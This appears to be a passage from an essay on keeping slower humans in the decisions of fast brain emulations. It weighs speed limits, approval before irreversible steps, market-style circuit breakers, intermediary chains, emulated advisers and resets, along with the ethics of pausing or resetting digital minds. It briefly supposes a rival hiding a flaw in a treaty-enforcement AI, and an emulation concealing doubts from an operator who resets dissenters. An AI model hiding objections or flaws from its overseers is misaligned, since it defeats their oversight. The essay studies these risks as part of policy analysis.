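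| Rule | Votes for the clan | Votes for the city |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per running mind | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Votes weighted by speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One vote per original | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Weighting votes by speed gives one woman's copies as much say as the whole city. This could be justified on the grounds that her copies live through as much subjective time as the city does, and so have as much life at stake in many decisions. That argument fails for decisions about a poison that harms only biological bodies. Giving each original person one vote, shared among all their copies, prevents people from gaining influence by copying themselves, but it may be unfair to copies who have lived apart for decades and become different people.

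Sometimes an action affects the copies themselves most. If an operator plans to run the biochemist in bursts of one subjective hour and delete each copy afterwards, the copies have more at stake than the city. The saved biochemist might agree to the plan in advance, and Overcoming Bias treats such an agreement much like a contract. Yet once a copy starts running, she may find that she wants to continue. It was her earlier self who agreed, and the original's moral habits offer little guidance on whether that agreement binds her.

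## What could keep slower humans in the decision?

Governments and operators could set rules to keep humans involved in fast emulations' decisions. The rules would have to deal with the long wait for a human answer, the number of questions copies would ask, the errors copies share, and the copies' tendency to defer mainly to one another. Nobody has tried these rules on an emulation, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, arguments about institutions and, for automatic halts, stock markets.

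### Speed limits

A legal limit on S would be the most direct way to shorten the wait, since emulations near S = 5 can still consult humans in the usual ways. Sandberg doubts that anyone can control the overall growth of computing, but thinks governments can certainly mandate particular speeds, as with the delays that keep stock markets from rewarding the very fastest traders.

Slower humans would also gain stability. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that if wars and revolutions were as frequent in digital minds' subjective time as they have been in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose a society of emulations has one revolution per subjective century. At a speedup of S = 1,000, a person who lives 80 years would see 800 revolutions, and at S = 5 she would see four.

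Rivals have to accept the same speed limit. If one laboratory keeps to S = 5 and another runs at S = 1,000, the second does as much thinking in a day as the first does in 200 days. A limit that everyone obeyed would remove much of the pressure to act without consulting slower humans. With the invented numbers from the biochemist example, waiting a week for the safety board was the better choice as long as her rival ran below about S = 9.

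Such an agreement would be easiest to reach early, while hardware still keeps emulations near S = 5 and nobody has to give anything up. Later it would need constant enforcement. Emulations running secretly at S = 1,000 would live through 82 years between monthly inspections, so meters on the hardware would have to report continuously. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to govern what happens on any computer able to run a digital mind, including privately owned ones.

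They also suggest that rivals could rely on "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement. The rivals could build one together, but the side with less expertise might miss a flaw that the other had hidden in it. To avoid this, the less expert side could design the bot and the more expert side could inspect it. This works only if the less expert side can build a good enough bot.

Enforcement also depends on computer security, because a thief who stole an emulation could run her outside the agreement. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open emulation research would make the technology safer if operators can keep their computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

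A speed limit makes an emulation's work more expensive even if everyone obeys it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation who runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. A slower emulation therefore needs that memory for longer to do the same work. If memory made up 1 per cent of the cost of running the biochemist at S = 1,000, slowing her to S = 5 would make each subjective hour about three times as expensive.

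The agreement would also have to cap each clan's total thinking time to keep the number of questions manageable. A speed limit would not reduce the errors that copies share. It would make humans more convenient to consult, but the biochemist's copies would still answer sooner than humans could.

### Pauses before irreversible steps

A narrower rule would let emulations work at any speed but require human approval before an action that nobody can undo. Such actions might include publishing a dangerous method, releasing an organism, deleting the last copy of a person, or making some changes to an emulation's own mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them.

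With such a list, the biochemist doesn't have to notice that a situation calls for advice. The rule requires her to ask even if she feels certain that publication is safe. The list also reduces the number of questions. If a thousand copies ran at S = 1,000 and one in a thousand of their questions concerned an irreversible step, humans would receive 1,000 questions a week and would need 25 reviewers instead of 25,000.

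The rule could pause the person or block only the action. If the operator pauses the biochemist while the board deliberates, she falls nineteen years behind her colleagues. If the operator blocks publication but lets her continue working, she keeps up with them, but she should have to submit a fixed version of her argument and ask again if she changes it. Blocking the action is milder, and it still works when she has copies, because the operator can block the whole clan's results.

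People can die while they wait for a decision, so a rule of this kind needs a deadline for the humans. Sandberg mentions that governments can also impose mandatory response times. In the earlier example of a pandemic that kills 1,000 people a day, a board that had to answer within one day instead of seven would save 6,000 lives. But short deadlines put reviewers in a position like that of the drone pilots Sandberg describes, who become the slowest part of the system as the machines around them get faster. The pilots take the blame both for poor performance and for morally questionable actions, although responsible judgment takes time. If the board misses its deadline, the safer default is to keep the block in place and pass the question to a second board.

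### Automatic halts on the stock market

Stock exchanges already use automatic pauses, called circuit breakers, to give people time to think when prices move too fast. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020) describes how they began in the United States. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, and the next year the financial industry adopted them to improve the flow of information and give traders more opportunity to assess it. The circuit breakers first stopped trading on 27 October 1997 and did not do so again until March 2020.

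Trading pauses when a share index falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day (MarketBeat, 2020). IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that the pause begins automatically and covers all shares and options.

Two features of this system would suit fast emulations. Nobody has to decide to stop in the middle of a crisis, and the halt applies to every trader at once, so cautious traders don't fall behind reckless ones by stopping.

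Trading stopped four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared the change in trading around these halts with the change in a comparison group. Just after the market reopened, prices swung more and the gap between buyers' and sellers' quoted prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. It also found that exchanges reopened at significantly different times after the same halt.

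An announced threshold might make matters worse by giving people a reason to hurry. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the worry that sellers will rush to trade before a halt and so trigger it, which economists call the "magnet effect". The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an international trade body, found no sign of this in March 2020. By its account, traders held back just before the halts, and afterwards share prices steadied and selling pressure eased. The WFE's members run the circuit breakers, so it has an interest in a favourable result. Four halts in one crisis can't settle the question, and earlier research, mostly on price limits for single shares, reached mixed conclusions.

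A halt for emulations would have to be longer to have the same effect. Circuit breakers stop trades but let traders go on thinking. In 15 calendar minutes, an emulation at S = 1,000 has more than ten subjective days to think, while the human who is supposed to catch up has barely started reading.

Choosing the trigger is the harder problem. Sandberg argues that circuit breakers stop only the events their designers described in advance, and may give a false sense of security about the rest. A good trigger has to measure something that is present whenever a halt is needed and absent otherwise. Trading volume and prices are sensible measures, but they can miss subtler warnings, such as a change in how share prices move together. The American rule can also miss a slow crash. If the index fell 6 per cent a day for five days, it would lose 27 per cent of its value without reaching the first threshold.

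Suppose the biochemist's operator installs a halt that activates whenever she orders a protein resembling a known poison. It would stop a dangerous order but not stop her from publishing her method, which names no protein. A reviewer who trusted the halt might look less closely at her publications.

### Instructions agreed in advance

Humans could also make some decisions in advance. Sandberg notes that when events move too fast for careful deliberation, people may still have time to start "cached" actions planned beforehand. Japan's earthquake warning system shuts down trains before the shock wave reaches them, and within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire. In both cases, people decided long beforehand what the machine should do.

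The safety board could give the biochemist instructions of the same kind. They might let her release the design of any single medicine that two outside laboratories have tested, but require her to ask before publishing a general design method. If a pandemic passed a stated death rate, they might allow her to send the method to five named institutes. On questions the instructions cover, she wouldn't have to wait and the board would have nothing to read. Because the instructions come from outsiders, they may also prevent an error that all her copies would make.

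The board's instructions fail when something happens that nobody foresaw. Sandberg calls this a "policy vacuum", in which people must act but no policy exists, and humans still need time at their own speed to understand the situation. Fast emulations would reach such situations often. At S = 1,000, instructions that the board revised once a calendar month would be 82 subjective years old before each revision. Rules written for protein science 82 years ago, in 1944, would cover little of what a biochemist does today, because nobody had yet worked out the complete sequence of a protein.

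An instruction broad enough to cover every case gives little guidance. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve instructions almost perfectly for millions of years, and one of its examples is an instruction to always do what a particular group of humans would have wanted. Even if that instruction were stored accurately, the biochemist would have to guess what those humans would want in a new case, as the viceroys did about the king of Spain, and her copies would probably guess the same. A better last instruction would be to hold back from irreversible steps in any case that her other instructions don't cover.

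### A chain of intermediaries

Humans could place a chain of slower emulations between themselves and the fast ones. Sandberg observes that large societies work in layers, with constitutions changing more slowly than laws and laws more slowly than policies or fashions. Empires dealt with slow communication by giving power to local governors who could respond quickly. He adds that meaningful control disappears when one layer loses touch with the next, and suggests that this contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial products.

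Suppose a thousand copies at S = 1,000 send their questions to a first level of intermediaries at S = 125. These pass what they can't settle to a second level at S = 16, which passes the rest to a third at S = 2, and the remainder goes to humans. If each level settles nine questions in ten, one in 1,000 reaches humans. If, as before, each question takes its reader an hour and everyone works a 40-hour week, the million questions the copies ask each week would occupy about 200 intermediaries at the first level, 156 at the second and 125 at the third. Only 1,000 questions would reach humans, and these would occupy 25 reviewers.

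| Who settles the question | Share of questions | Subjective wait for a copy at S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary at S = 125 | 90% | 8 hours |
| Intermediary at S = 16 | 9% | About 3 days |
| Intermediary at S = 2 | 0.9% | About 24 days |
| Human who replies in a day | 0.1% | About 2.8 years |

These times don't include waiting in a queue. Most questions get a quick answer, but those that reach a human, which are likely to be the most important, take about 24 days longer than before because of the time they spend in the chain.

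Each level in a chain of emulations may also settle a question that it should have passed on. If each of three levels recognises an important question 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 73 per cent of them reach a human. The lost questions may be of a particular kind. A chain staffed by emulated biochemists might handle chemistry well but never pass on a question about the public's right to decide, because none of them saw it as a separate question.

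Humans could look for such losses by reading a random sample of the questions that intermediaries had settled. Five extra reviewers could check 200 a week. If 1 per cent of the settled questions should have gone to a human, the reviewers would find about two a week, which would suggest that the intermediaries were wrongly settling about 10,000 a week. Most of those mistakes would go uncorrected, but the humans could then retrain or replace the intermediaries. Any intermediary should also be able to send a question straight to the humans.

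Hanson expects managers in firms of emulations to run faster than their staff, but in this chain the slower levels would have authority over the faster ones. The fast copies would have to accept rulings from people who had thought about a matter for less subjective time and knew less about recent work. They might accept this from a court, since people obey courts even though they are slow, but the slower levels would need power over publication, money or hardware to enforce their rulings.

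### Emulated advisers

If the members of the safety board were emulations at S = 1,000, they could deliberate for a subjective week and reply in ten calendar minutes. This would be most valuable in emergencies. By Sandberg's figures, a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves hardly any time to find out whether a launch was an accident. Emulated advisers at the same speed would have nearly three and a half subjective days in those five minutes.

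Emulations could supply information and correct errors as well as they could before their scans, as long as they stayed in touch with the outside world. It is much less clear whether they could give permission on behalf of slower humans who are still alive. A person can appoint an agent to sign contracts for her, and citizens let a parliament decide for them. An emulation made yesterday knows its original's wishes better than any agent or member of parliament. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds a person responsible for what she did when she was younger.

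But people who appoint an agent can usually follow what he does and dismiss him. An emulated representative at S = 1,000 lives through 38 years in a fortnight, and by the end she may want different things from the people she speaks for. She also has different interests from the start, because a poison that threatens them can't hurt her. If scanning destroys the brain, as Hanson expects of the first scans, living people could only be represented by somebody else's emulation.

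Short mandates would reduce the drift. A representative could start from a recent scan, spend one subjective week on one question and then report. She could approve reversible steps, which the people she represents could cancel later. Irreversible steps should need permission from the slower humans themselves, except in an emergency for which they have authorised her in advance.

The advisers would also have to come from varied originals. Nine copies with strongly correlated errors would count as little more than one independent person. Nine advisers from different originals would count as about 2.6 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration.

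A panel drawn from the emulations already running might leave out most kinds of people. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, summarises Hanson's expectation that about a thousand clans, copied from elite humans, would dominate an economy of emulations. Their members would tend to be intelligent, conscientious, hard-working and at or beyond a peak working age of 40 to 50, and most might be men. Oesterheld has reservations about these forecasts and expects more regulation than Hanson does. But if Hanson is even roughly right, a government that wanted farmers, nurses or the very old on its panels would have to pay for scans that no employer would buy.

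How the panel is selected matters as much as how varied it is. If the biochemist could choose her own panel, she would probably pick people who tend to agree with her, even without meaning to. An office outside her clan could instead draw the members by lot and reserve a few places for biological humans, who would answer last but could delay an irreversible step.

### Returning to a saved state

An operator could also limit how far emulations drift from human values by regularly restoring them to a saved state, as Shulman's superorganisms would. Sandberg suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity, and that faster thinking uses it up sooner. If the biochemist returned to her saved state after every subjective year, she would never have more than a year of experience beyond the person humans had decided to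 trust.

Like Shulman's short-lived copies, she would also lose what she had learned, including any correction from a human, unless she left a note that her next self believed. At S = 1,000, she would restart from the saved state about 82 times a month, and without good notes she could ask the same question each time. Each restart would bring back any blind spots she had when the operator saved that state.

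Bostrom and Shulman propose a less destructive use of saved states, in which an earlier version of a mind evaluates later changes to it and can approve or veto them after seeing their effects. A version of the biochemist saved last month could question the current one and tell the safety board whether she had changed for the worse. The board would learn this without erasing anything. The earlier version might reject a real moral improvement because she hadn't lived through the reasons for it, so humans should treat her opinion as evidence and not as a final ruling.

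### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Wait | Number of questions | Shared error | Copies deferring to one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of S = 5 | Much shorter | Lower per copy, but more copies can cancel the gain | No effect | Some help |
| Approval before irreversible steps | Unchanged, unless she pauses | Far fewer | Helps if the reviewer is an outsider | Helps for the listed steps |
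| Automatic halt | Gives humans time | Few | No effect alone | No effect alone |
| Standing instructions | None in foreseen cases | Far fewer | Helps in foreseen cases | Little effect |
| Chain of intermediaries | Short for most, slightly longer for the rest | 1,000 become one | Depends on who the intermediaries are | May get worse |
| Emulated advisers | Almost none | Manageable with enough hardware | Helps if the originals vary | Helps, but leaves biological humans out |
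| Varied originals | No effect alone | No effect | Helps most | Helps |
| Return to a saved state | No effect | May rise through repetition | No effect | Preserves the habit of asking humans, if she had it |

No single arrangement deals with all four problems, but some combinations come close. A common speed limit and a cap on each clan's total thinking time would keep the wait and the number of questions manageable. Requiring a mixed panel's approval for irreversible steps would address shared error and the copies' reliance on one another, provided the copies did not choose the panel. This combination depends most on agreement among rivals. Without a common speed limit, an operator could still require approval for irreversible steps, but each delay would set it back against its rivals.

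### What it does to a person to pause or reset her

These measures also affect the emulated person. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a digital worker called Emma. She is a composite of thousands of brain scans rather than an emulation of one person, but she thinks at least as well as a human adult. To make her safe, her makers confine her, limit her abilities, deceive her about where she is, and erase her memory when she makes a choice they dislike. Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment would gravely wrong a human and therefore probably wrongs her. They think it would need a justification even if her makers were unsure she was conscious, because a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's is enough to require one.

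A short pause seems the easiest of these measures to defend, since it takes no subjective time from the biochemist and leaves her memories intact. The harm is that her husband would age and her fast colleagues would move on without her. A Gizmodo article about Sandberg's work raises the question of whether a human emulation has "time-rate rights", meaning a right to live in real time so that it can take part properly in the non-digital world. If it does, a pause of several years would violate that right, though a speed limit of S = 5 would not.

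Pausing an emulation indefinitely comes close to killing. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it would also be wrong to do it to an emulation in the same condition. He recognises that this could leave society with many emulated "patients" who need costly hardware. A rule that allows pauses should therefore set a date by which the operator must restart the emulation.

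Slowing somebody down is harder to judge. Bradley and Saad say that limiting Emma's abilities for other people's benefit wrongs her, and that lifting the limits later would not undo the wrong. A general speed limit would also restrict emulations for the sake of others, but at S = 5 they would still think faster than any human, and the limit would apply equally to every clan. Bradley and Saad treat Emma's lack of a vote as a separate wrong, so a limit that emulations helped to set would be easier to justify than one that humans imposed on them.

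Resetting does the most harm. If the biochemist returns to a state saved a subjective year ago, a year of her life disappears, along with its friendships and discoveries. Someone who cares only about psychological connection might compare this to amnesia. Others would say the operator has killed one person and started another. Backups would help only as long as they survived, and Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys them. Keeping every state would also take a lot of storage. One copy reset every subjective year at S = 1,000 would leave 1,000 saved people behind each calendar year. At 3.4 million gigabytes each, they would fill 3.4 billion gigabytes if stored whole.

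Philosophers disagree about whether compensation can make up for such treatment. Bostrom and Shulman think that digital minds may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and that saving their states would let society compensate them later, when it no longer needs such strict measures. Bradley and Saad reply to a similar proposal that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, and that a gift to one person can't repair a wrong done to another. If the operator deletes one copy and rewards the next, the deleted copy gets nothing. Later compensation therefore makes more sense for pausing, because the same person is there afterward to receive it.

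Her consent would help only if she gave it freely and knew what she was agreeing to. Both works warn against engineered consent, in which an operator shapes someone's wishes until she agrees. Bradley and Saad add that agreeing once doesn't guarantee that she would still agree after her mind has changed. An operator might answer that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse if it got ahead. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning self-fulfilling, because if every company acts on it, they create the race they fear.

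Harsh treatment could also weaken the habit of consulting humans, which the rules are meant to protect. Bradley and Saad observe that a prisoner may obey the prison's rules without sharing its aims. If the biochemist expects her operator to reset her whenever she voices a doubt or disagrees with an answer, she has good reason to keep her doubts to herself. The operator could promise never to reset anyone for asking a question or raising an objection, and give an outside body the power to enforce the promise.
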